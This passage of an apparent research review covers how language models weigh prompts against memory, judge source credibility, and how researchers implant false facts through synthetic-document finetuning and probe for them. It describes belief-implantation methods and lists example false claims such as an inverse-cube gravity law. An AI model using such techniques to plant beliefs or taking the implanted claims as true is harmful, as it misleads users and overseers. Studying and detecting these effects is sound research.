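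### A conflict does not show that memory is right

A conflict signal can at most show that the model's memory disagrees with the prompt. Suppose a model has wrongly learned that Obama was born in Chicago, and the prompt contains an accurate biography that says Honolulu. The two conflict just as much as they would if the memory were correct and the biography false. Zhao and colleagues defined the remembered answer as whatever the model said without a passage, and their probe's labels do not reflect how many sources support that answer.

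The signal could still be indirect evidence that the model has learned something, since a passage can only contradict an answer the model already has. But associated hallucinations also come from strong recall. To test whether conflict signals are related to attestation, researchers would have to contradict claims that the training text supports to different degrees, including popular misconceptions, and check whether the signal changes.

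A model's memory can also contain conflicting answers. *Where Knowledge Collides* (2026) compares a version of GPT2-XL trained on contradictory facts with one trained on consistent facts. Both became more certain of their next token at the same rate through the middle layers, and they differed only in the last few layers, from layer 40 onwards. A probe that reads a middle layer might therefore miss a conflict within memory.

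### When the passage and memory agree

If a passage repeats something a model has already learned, the answer doesn't reveal which of the two the model used. Yu, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *The Attribution Blind Spot*, looked for a difference in the activations. They ran each prompt with and without the passage and subtracted one activation from the other at the last token:

d = h_with − h_without

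At each selected layer, they measured d along the direction in which these differences vary most. A classifier then used these measurements and a few statistics of the output to predict whether the passage had been in the model's training data.

On WikiMIA, a dataset of Wikipedia passages, the new method's AUROC ranged from 0.71 to 0.95 across nine models. Standard methods based on the probability of the text scored only 0.55 to 0.60. On another dataset, MIMIR, the new method fell to chance, scoring between 0.485 and 0.552.

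Yu and colleagues attribute this failure to MIMIR's seen and unseen texts coming from different collections. This is puzzling, because such a difference would normally make the two groups easier to separate. The high scores on WikiMIA may be the less reliable result. Its seen passages are older than its unseen ones, and *Blind Baselines Beat Membership Inference Attacks for Foundation Models* (2024) explains that date differences can reveal the labels without access to the model. *The Surprising Effectiveness of Membership Inference with Simple N-Gram Coverage* (2025) also notes this weakness in WikiMIA.

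Performance changed little when Yu and colleagues matched passages by topic, but they did not match them by date. They describe the unseen passages as coming from after February 2018. Models such as Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5 appeared in 2024, so they had probably trained on much of that text too.

Even correct labels would not show which source the model used, because a model can remember an answer and still read it from the passage. Yu and colleagues acknowledge this and do not claim to identify the source of any single answer.

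*Probing for Knowledge Attribution in Large Language Models* (2026) takes a more direct approach, using a probe to classify answers as coming from context or memory. When the researchers paired known facts with unrelated passages, the probe attributed 92% of the answers to memory, so it was not just detecting the presence of a passage. When the answer was in both the passage and the model's memory, the probe attributed 87.1% of answers to the passage, but this figure is harder to check because either could have been the source.

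### Named sources and repeated claims

During training, models can learn to absorb more from sources that were reliable before. A prompt can instead name its sources openly. *Whose Facts Win?* tests how this affects a choice between two contradictory claims about invented people, places and organisations. The researchers put each claim in its own table and attributed the tables to invented sources. They measured how much the sources changed the probability of an answer:

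preference = P(A, with sources) − P(A, without sources)

A model might give answer A a probability of 50% without sources. If that rises to 65% when a government agency supports A and a social media user supports B, the model's preference for the agency is 15 percentage points. The researchers tested both orders of the tables because models often favour an answer based on its position.

Across 13 open models, government agencies ranked highest overall, followed by newspapers, then private individuals and social media users. Eleven of the models ranked both kinds of institution above both kinds of individual. Models also favoured newspapers with larger circulations and social media accounts with more followers.

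Repeating the weaker source's claim reversed the ranking. The researchers compared one table from a government agency with three ways of presenting a rival claim from social media. The results table shows how much each way changed the average preference, compared with presenting a single table from one user.

| Presentation of the social media claim | Average change |
|---|---|
| One table that names two different users | 6 points |
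| Two identical tables from the same user | 30 points |
| Two identical tables from two different users | 34 points |

Adding a second source without repeating the table had little effect, and the models still favoured the government. Repeating the table had a large effect, even when the same user repeated it. In this experiment, the models therefore responded mainly to repetition, whereas treating agreement as corroboration would require responding to the number of sources. Instructing the models to consider credibility and ignore simple repetition reduced the effect, but usually not enough to restore the original ranking.

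The researchers also finetuned Gemma-3-4B to reduce this bias. They trained a copy of the model to give the same answer probabilities when a table was repeated as the original gave when it was not, and to keep its answers to prompts without repetition close to the original's. Combined with a prompt about credibility, this training cut the effect of repeating an unattributed claim that contradicted a government source by 79.2%, from 45.9 to 9.55 points. The model kept 72.5% of its original preference for the government source.

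This shows that training can reduce repetition bias in one small model, including with kinds of sources not used in finetuning. But it doesn't teach the model to recognise corroboration. Finetuning also brought the effect of two tables from different users closer to that of one table naming both users. A model trained this way might give too little weight to independent reports.

### Judging a source and using the judgement

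A model can misuse source information in two ways. Its assessment of a source's reliability may be wrong, or the assessment may be right but have no effect on its answer. Ashkinaze, Kurek and colleagues (2026) introduced a benchmark called Learn2Discern in *Information Discernment in Large Language Models* to separate these problems. They asked a model a question with a numerical answer, then told it that a real news outlet had given a particular figure and asked again. The figure was the true value multiplied by a third, a half, one, two or three. They chose the outlets from 132 with published reliability scores.

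Across 13 models, the correlation between how much a model changed its answer and the outlet's reliability was only 0.03, so models seem to take little account of reliability. The correlation with the outlet's popularity was also very weak, at 0.07. Larger and newer models did no better at using reliability, although the newest model tested was GPT-5, from 2025.

To find out why, Ashkinaze and colleagues had the models rate each outlet before answering again. These ratings correlated with the published scores at 0.41, so the models could judge outlets moderately well. The changes in their answers correlated at 0.46 with their own ratings, but at only 0.09 with the published scores. Both problems therefore contribute. The 0.46 may overstate how much models normally use their judgement, because the prompt had just asked them to state it.

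Learn2Discern also tests whether models accept claims that would improve their answers. If T is the truth, P₁ the first answer and C the outlet's figure, the possible improvement is

I = |P₁ − T| − |C − T|

If the true value is 100 and the model first answers 150, a claim of 200 gives I = 50 − 100 = −50, because accepting it would increase the error from 50 to 100. The correlation between I and the size of the change ranged from −0.25 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 0.22 for GPT-5. When its first answer was correct and the claim was false, GPT-5 kept its answer 92% of the time, compared with 53% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

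A model could resist a prompt that contradicts its memory because it has an internal signal for well-attested facts, or because it has a general tendency to keep the same answer. General knowledge could also help it reject a false figure, since a model that has not stored the correct number may still have enough related information to rule out one three times too high.

A single reliability score per outlet is also limited because a source may be reliable about some subjects and not others. Guan (2026), in *Whom to Trust About the Unseen*, tested this with two informants in a fictional village. One had correctly predicted the river level in 18 of 20 weeks and the other in 10 of 20. Six models then rated explanations of village events from 0 to 100. For example, the proposed causes of a fever included goat pens and spirits at a burial ground.

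In five of the six models, support from the better forecaster raised the rating of natural explanations by 18 to 30 points more than support from the worse one. For spiritual explanations, the difference was at most 6 points, possibly because their ratings started near zero. But when Guan told the models that spirits existed in the village, the gap between natural and spiritual explanations remained in four of the five and disappeared only in Qwen3.5-27B.

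The wording of a claim also affects which speaker the models favour. Guan gave the models vague New Age statements attributed to either a physicist or a spiritual leader. People in an earlier study had found the physicist more credible, but the models mostly favoured the spiritual leader. When Guan rewrote the statements in physics vocabulary, most of the preferences switched to the physicist, although the statements were still meaningless. The models seem to have responded to how well the speaker matched the style.

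### Credibility inside the model

The experiments in *Whose Facts Win?* and Learn2Discern are behavioural, as are Guan's main studies. They measure answers, ratings or output probabilities, not activations. Guan also tried steering two models, but the steering direction affected unrelated claims too, so Guan does not count the result as evidence about the mechanism.

Liao and Cao (2026), in *Brand-as-Memory*, measured activations in models that read images as well as text. They showed Qwen2.5-VL-7B pictures of news pages with different newspaper names and asked whether each was a credible news source. The balance between "Yes" and "No" correlated with professional ratings at 0.88, though with only eight outlets the uncertainty is large (0.26 to 1.00). Copying activations from one page to another began to change the judgement at layer 19 and had reversed it by layer 21.

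Steering this signal reduced the influence of the outlet's name, relative to the article's content, by 41%. But the question was about the news source, so some reliance on its name was appropriate. The result is better evidence that the model stores a reputation for each outlet than that it judges individual claims badly.

*Trust, but Don't Verify* (Pradhan and Goley, 2026) comes closer to testing whether models distinguish sound evidence from evidence that only looks sound. Models read a workplace conversation in which four sources gave estimates and one described its method. Some versions included impossible statistics, such as a confidence interval far too narrow for a survey of 2,400 customers. When asked to review that claim alone, all six models identified the flaw at least 95% of the time. But in the conversation, impossible statistics still increased the source's influence by about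 74% as much as valid ones did.

Pradhan and Goley then trained probes on a Qwen and an OLMo model. One probe, which separated appropriate descriptions of a method from irrelevant technical jargon, transferred to other professional fields with AUROCs of 0.83 and 0.92. Another, which separated valid statistics from impossible ones, often transferred when the models read a claim alone, although its direction sometimes reversed between fields. When the models read the full conversation, its transfer fell to about chance, and a nonlinear probe did no better.

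These results suggest that when the models compare sources, they track whether a source sounds methodical but not whether its numbers are possible. Written reasoning did not restore the validity signal, since the probe's transfer was still near chance just after it. Naming the exact checks in the prompt did not solve the problem either, because where it reduced trust in the impossible statistics, it also reduced trust in the valid ones.

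## False facts implanted by training as a test

Truth, plausibility and attestation usually go together, so a probe that succeeds on ordinary facts could be detecting any of them. Researchers can separate the three by writing thousands of documents that treat a false claim as true, training a model on them, and comparing the model's activations for the claim with those for genuine knowledge. They can also compare activations for the same sentence before and after this training, which changes the amount of text supporting the sentence but not its wording or truth value.

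A model learns about the world only through text, but it could still represent an implanted claim as false because the claim conflicts with everything else it has learned. The claim should then stay on the false side of a truth direction. If the direction instead tracks what the training text presents as true, as the account by Ravfogel and colleagues suggests, the claim should move to the true side and the fact it replaces should move to the false side.

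### Writing the evidence

*Modifying LLM Beliefs with Synthetic Document Finetuning* (Wang, Griffin and colleagues, 2025) describes how to produce the documents. A researcher first supplies a detailed description of a world in which the claim is true. The description for the claim that traders unconsciously favour prices related to the Fibonacci sequence includes an invented discoverer, Dr. Elena Marconi, and an invented analysis of 14 million trades. A language model then extracts the key facts and lists types of document that might mention them, such as news articles and textbooks. It plans and writes many documents of each type, then revises each one for realism and consistency. Finally, the researchers train the target model to predict this text, as in pretraining.

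Slocum and colleagues used this method to implant 24 false claims, each in a separate copy of Llama 3.3 70B. They sorted the claims by how strongly each conflicted with what the model had already learned.

| Class | Claims | Example | Conflict with earlier training |
|---|---|---|---|
| After the training cutoff | 5 | Indonesia withdrew its application to join BRICS in January 2025 | None, because the pretraining text ends before the event |
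| Before the training cutoff | 5 | The golfer Dustin Johnson rejected a move to LIV Golf in 2022 | Contradicts news reports but not general knowledge |
| Subtle | 5 | Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane from the air | Sounds plausible but conflicts with technical knowledge |
| Egregious | 9 | Gravity follows an inverse cube law | Contradicts basic science or history |

The researchers mixed the synthetic documents about each claim with an equal number of ordinary web pages. They also started every synthetic document with the same marker, but did not train the model to predict it. Without these precautions, the model tended to bring up the claim in unrelated conversations. One model, trained on false claims about a drug for a neurological disease, mentioned the drug when a user asked about careers in healthcare policy.

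Most of the finetuned models kept asserting the false claims when challenged. Telling a model that its recent training included something false, and asking it to answer from common sense and first principles, lowered its agreement with the claim only slightly. Egregiously false claims held up less well. For example, the model trained on the inverse cube law used it to solve physics problems, but identified it as false when asked to find the error in a text that stated it.

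For comparison, Slocum and colleagues put each claim in the system prompt of a model without this training. The prompted models also used the claims in many tasks, but often abandoned them when challenged.

### Ordinary truth probes

The first probe test uses a truth direction learned from ordinary facts. Slocum and colleagues trained a logistic-regression probe on 200 true and false statements about which of two categories a text belongs to, such as whether a text about an airline describes a company or a plant. They gave the probe multiple-choice questions about each implanted claim, once with the implanted answer and once with the correct one. They counted a question as inverted only if the probe classified the implanted answer as true and the correct answer as false.

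On most questions in every class except the egregious claims, the probes classified the implanted claim as true and the original fact as false, so the new documents had done more than add a second acceptable answer. Wang and colleagues had found much the same in Claude 3.5 Haiku with a difference-of-means probe trained on Spanish translations.

Claims in the system prompt had a similar effect on the probes, even though the models often gave these claims up when challenged. A standard probe can therefore classify a claim as true because of what is in the current prompt. Truth directions shifted in a similar way during the conversations that Lampinen and colleagues replayed to Gemma. However, when Slocum and colleagues told the models that their training had included false facts, the inversion rate fell more for prompted claims than for implanted ones.

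The test's format is another reason for caution, because the probe learned from examples in which the model chooses between two options, and the test questions have the same form. It may have learned to detect whether an answer is the one the model would choose, which would add little to asking the model. On ordinary chat exchanges, the probes often classified the false answers as true even in the original model, so those results are inconclusive.

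### Probes trained to find the implants

Implanted claims that resemble true ones along an ordinary truth direction might still differ from them along another. Slocum and colleagues looked for such a direction using "adversarial probes". They implanted 20 false and 20 true claims in a single copy of the smaller Llama 3.1 8B, and also used 20 facts they had not implanted. For each of the 60 topics, they trained a linear probe on questions about the other 59, labelling every answer by whether it was actually true, and tested the probe on the topic left out.

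If the probe correctly classifies an implanted falsehood that was not in its training data, that falsehood must share some internal feature with the others. The true implants are there to rule out the possibility that this feature only indicates that the model learned a claim recently or from synthetic documents. The model learned the true implants in the same way, so a probe that relied on such a feature would misclassify them as false.

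The probes detected most of the implanted falsehoods, including the subtle ones that the ordinary probes had missed. But they missed all the claims about events after the cutoff and three of the five about earlier events. Slocum and colleagues conclude that a linear probe cannot distinguish these claims from genuine knowledge. When they left the true implants out of the probe's training data, it detected more of the claims about earlier events but still missed those about later events.

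A likely explanation is that the probes detect a remaining conflict between the new documents and the pretraining text. Claims about events after the pretraining text ended create no such conflict, so the implanted documents are the model's only evidence, whether or not the claims are true. Two of the five "false" later events, as worded in the paper's appendix, really happened: the shooting of two Minnesota lawmakers in June 2025 and the announcement of a new theory of gravity by physicists at Aalto University.

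These results come from one layer of one fairly small model, with only a few claims in each class. A probe can also detect only features that the claims share, so the model could retain some trace of the original fact about Dustin Johnson that this test would miss.

### What the successful probes picked up

Slocum and colleagues compared a similar probe's direction with the features of a sparse autoencoder to find out what separates the detectable falsehoods from true claims. They examined the 20 features that contributed most, some of which were obviously related to falsehood. One feature that responds to conspiracy theories and another that responds to errors such as calling Toronto the capital of Canada both pushed the probe towards "false".

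Other features were less expected. A feature for hypothetical scenarios, such as hitting a baseball pitched at 90% of the speed of light, also pushed towards "false". Features for what is statistically normal, or for cautious and traditional choices, pushed towards "true".

The features for normality may reflect the wording of the synthetic documents, which use words such as "surprising" and "unexpected" much more often than ordinary web pages do. When asked whether it has any surprising beliefs, a finetuned model often reveals the implanted claim. The probe may therefore detect that the model learned a claim as surprising, which doesn't require the model to doubt it. Many people, for example, fully believe that a banana is botanically a berry and still find it odd.

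The hypothetical feature is harder to dismiss, because a model might use a claim while representing it as hypothetical rather than true. But the interpretation is based on reading example texts, and Slocum and colleagues did not test whether changing these features changes the model's answers about the claims.

### Documents that admit they are false

Another experiment by Slocum and colleagues bears more directly on attestation. They began every synthetic document with a notice that the text was synthetic and meant to make models believe something false. In a stronger version, the notice also listed the false parts. The models easily recognised such documents as untrustworthy when asked about them, but training on the documents still implanted all but the egregious claims about as well as it did without the notices.

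The training texts in this experiment were openly labeled as false, so they repeated the implanted claims thousands of times without attesting them. The result makes some sense given how training works. The label is short, and the model still has to predict the hundreds of tokens of confident prose after it, which is easier if it has learned the claim.

Only one variation prevented implantation for every class of claim. Slocum and colleagues trained a model on chats in which a system prompt called the claim false and told the model to pretend it was true. Once they removed that prompt, the model no longer endorsed the claim. They suggest that the model had learned to play a role and kept it separate from its usual answers. Putting the same instruction at the top of ordinary documents did not fully prevent implantation. A model can therefore learn a claim without adopting it, but a warning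 alone does not seem to be enough to keep it from adopting the claim.

### Words for falsehood

Sutradhar and Roger looked for signs of disbelief without training a truth probe. Their method converts a middle-layer activation into a ranking of words that the activation makes the model more likely to produce. For the activation hₗ at layer l, the ranking comes from

U · norm(Jₗ hₗ)

Here Jₗ is a matrix that estimates how a change at layer l affects the model's final activation. The model's own last steps, the rescaling "norm" and the output matrix U, then turn the result into a score for every token. This tool is called a Jacobian lens. Sutradhar and Roger counted how many of the ten highest-scoring tokens were words such as "false", "wrong" or "mistaken", in English or Chinese.

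They placed a claim in the system prompt of Qwen3-8B and took the count just after the model read it. They compared the original model with the copies they finetuned on one false claim each. The table shows the average count over the middle layers.

| Model | Claim in the prompt | Falsity words in the top ten |
|---|---|---|
| Original | True | 0.007 |
| Original | False | 0.534 |
| Finetuned on the claim | False | 0.006 |
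| Finetuned on a different false claim | False | 0.324 |

The last two rows are the most informative because both kinds of model had the same amount of training on the same kind of document. A general effect of finetuning therefore can't explain why the words almost vanish in only one case, so the difference has to come from the documents about that particular claim. Finetuning also has a general effect, since the count for other false claims fell by about 40%. This fits the same models' weaker performance when asked whether invented things are real or fictional.

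Finetuning could also have changed the activations so much that the lens no longer worked. Sutradhar and Roger therefore fitted a new lens for each trained model, and the results stayed the same.

A low count of falsity words doesn't measure how firmly a model holds a claim. In the model trained to accept any claim placed in a tag, the count was unrelated to whether a claim survived two rounds of objections from a user (a correlation of 0.03). In a version trained further to stop citing the tag, claims with more falsity words were less likely to survive (−0.37). The count also can't distinguish a claim the model accepts from one it has no opinion about, because neither should lead it to produce falsity words.

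### Effects on neighbouring beliefs

If a model accepts a new claim as it would a fact, its related beliefs should change too. A 2025 forum post, *What Happens When You Train Models on False Facts?*, tested this in Llama 3 models with 3 and 8 billion parameters. Each model was trained on one of three false claims: wrong instructions for baking cakes, the 2024 discovery of a dwarf planet called MakeMake II, or the idea that the results of calculations depend on location.

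For each claim, the author used a language model to generate 20 statements that the claim would make more likely, along with their negations, and checked them by hand. For example, if astronomers had found a new dwarf planet, schools would be more likely to have updated their science curricula. A difference-of-means probe trained on Spanish translations gave each statement a probability of being true. The table shows these probabilities before and after finetuning.

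| Claim | Model | The claim itself | Consequences | Negated consequences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cake baking | 3B | 0.27 → 0.80 | 0.48 → 0.75 | 0.40 → 0.34 |
| Cake baking | 8B | 0.09 → 0.47 | 0.47 → 0.45 | 0.40 → 0.35 |
| Dwarf planet | 3B | 0.94 → 0.99 | 0.82 → 0.87 | 0.38 → 0.38 |
| Dwarf planet | 8B | 0.85 → 0.94 | 0.68 → 0.62 | 0.29 → 0.26 |
| Variable mathematics | 3B | 0.68 → 0.89 | 0.64 → 0.74 | 0.59 → 0.37 |
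| Variable mathematics | 8B | 0.40 → 0.94 | 0.44 → 0.60 | 0.54 → 0.28 |

Training always made the implanted claim more probable. In the smaller model, it also made the claim's consequences more probable. In the larger model, the consequences clearly became more probable only for the claim about mathematics. However, the smaller model's scores also changed for unrelated statements, which should have stayed the same, so some of the apparent spread to consequences may be a general effect of training. The larger model's changes were more specific to the claim.

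Before either model had seen any documents about the dwarf planet MakeMake II, the probes gave its invented discovery a probability of 0.94 and 0.85 of being true. Astronomers do find new objects, so the claim is plausible, and that seems to have been enough for a high score. A truth probe can therefore give a high score to a claim the model has never read, although this is only one example, and a probe that gives variable mathematics 0.68 is clearly unreliable.

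Finetuning also made ordinary true and false statements harder to separate. In the larger model, the gap between their average scores fell from 0.88 to between 0.67 and 0.78, and it fell even when the author fitted a new probe. Training on travel-booking dialogues or general assistant conversations had almost no effect, which the author takes as evidence that false facts are responsible. But training on correct mathematics problems also reduced the gap, to 0.75, so a change of subject or style may be enough to cause much of the drop.

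### Prior plausibility

The forum post also reports that related statements that began with the lowest probabilities rose the most, and those that began with the highest fell the most. Part of this is unavoidable, since a statement that starts at 0.95 has almost no room to rise. Noisy scores near 0 or 1 also tend to be less extreme when measured again, although the unrelated statements showed no such trend.

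This appears to conflict with the finding of Slocum and colleagues that implausible claims are harder to implant. In their experiments, the probability the original model gave the false answers explained roughly 60% of the variation in success on most tests. But a claim can rise a lot and still finish low. In the larger Llama model, the cake claim rose by 0.38 and finished at 0.47, while the dwarf planet claim rose by only 0.09 and finished at 0.94. The outcome seems to depend both on the new documents and on how well the claim fits what the model had already learned.

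### From implanted claims to attested facts

Comparing the same claim before and after finetuning is the closest thing in this literature to a direct test of attestation. Most experiments compare different sentences, which can differ in plausibility, wording or familiarity, while this one keeps the sentence the same and changes its textual support. Ordinary truth probes then classify the claim differently, which is good evidence that the truth direction responds to the training text about a specific claim and not only to how plausible the claim sounds. It is equally good evidence that the direction does not track truth independently of that text.

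However, this kind of support is only part of attestation, because the documents add repetition and variety but no independent sources. The documents with warnings suggest that training can implant a claim without texts that endorse it. If the model recorded how well sources support a claim, it should have treated a document labeled false very differently from a news report.

It is also uncertain how far the results apply to facts learned in pretraining. But Wang and colleagues found that, for true events after the training cutoff, synthetic documents worked about as well as real documents of the kind used in pretraining, and sometimes better. So the use of generated text is probably not the main difference between implanted facts and those learned in pretraining.

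The way the model encounters the text differs much more. In pretraining, reports of an event are scattered among many unrelated documents, and false versions appear alongside true ones. Text asserting an implanted claim makes up half or more of the final stage of training, and hardly any text contradicts it. This probably leaves traces that ordinary facts don't. When Slocum and colleagues finetuned a small Qwen model on synthetic documents alone, its activations shifted toward the implanted topic even on unrelated web pages. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) reports that using fewer documents or mixing in other text reduces this bias, but that both also affect how far the model accepts the claim. Models also retain some record of what they learned last, which in this case is the implanted claim.

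Because of these differences, implanted claims could resemble genuine knowledge either more or less than widely repeated errors from pretraining do. A model sees corrections to a popular misconception throughout training, which could leave clearer signs of conflict than an implant does. But the misconception would lack the artificial traces that help a probe detect an implant.

Researchers also can't calibrate their probes on an implanted belief by simply assuming the model adopted it. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) points out that checking whether a model has adopted an implanted belief requires essentially the same methods as checking any other belief. The model might be playing a role, or it might hold the belief only in some contexts, as the model with the inverse cube law did.
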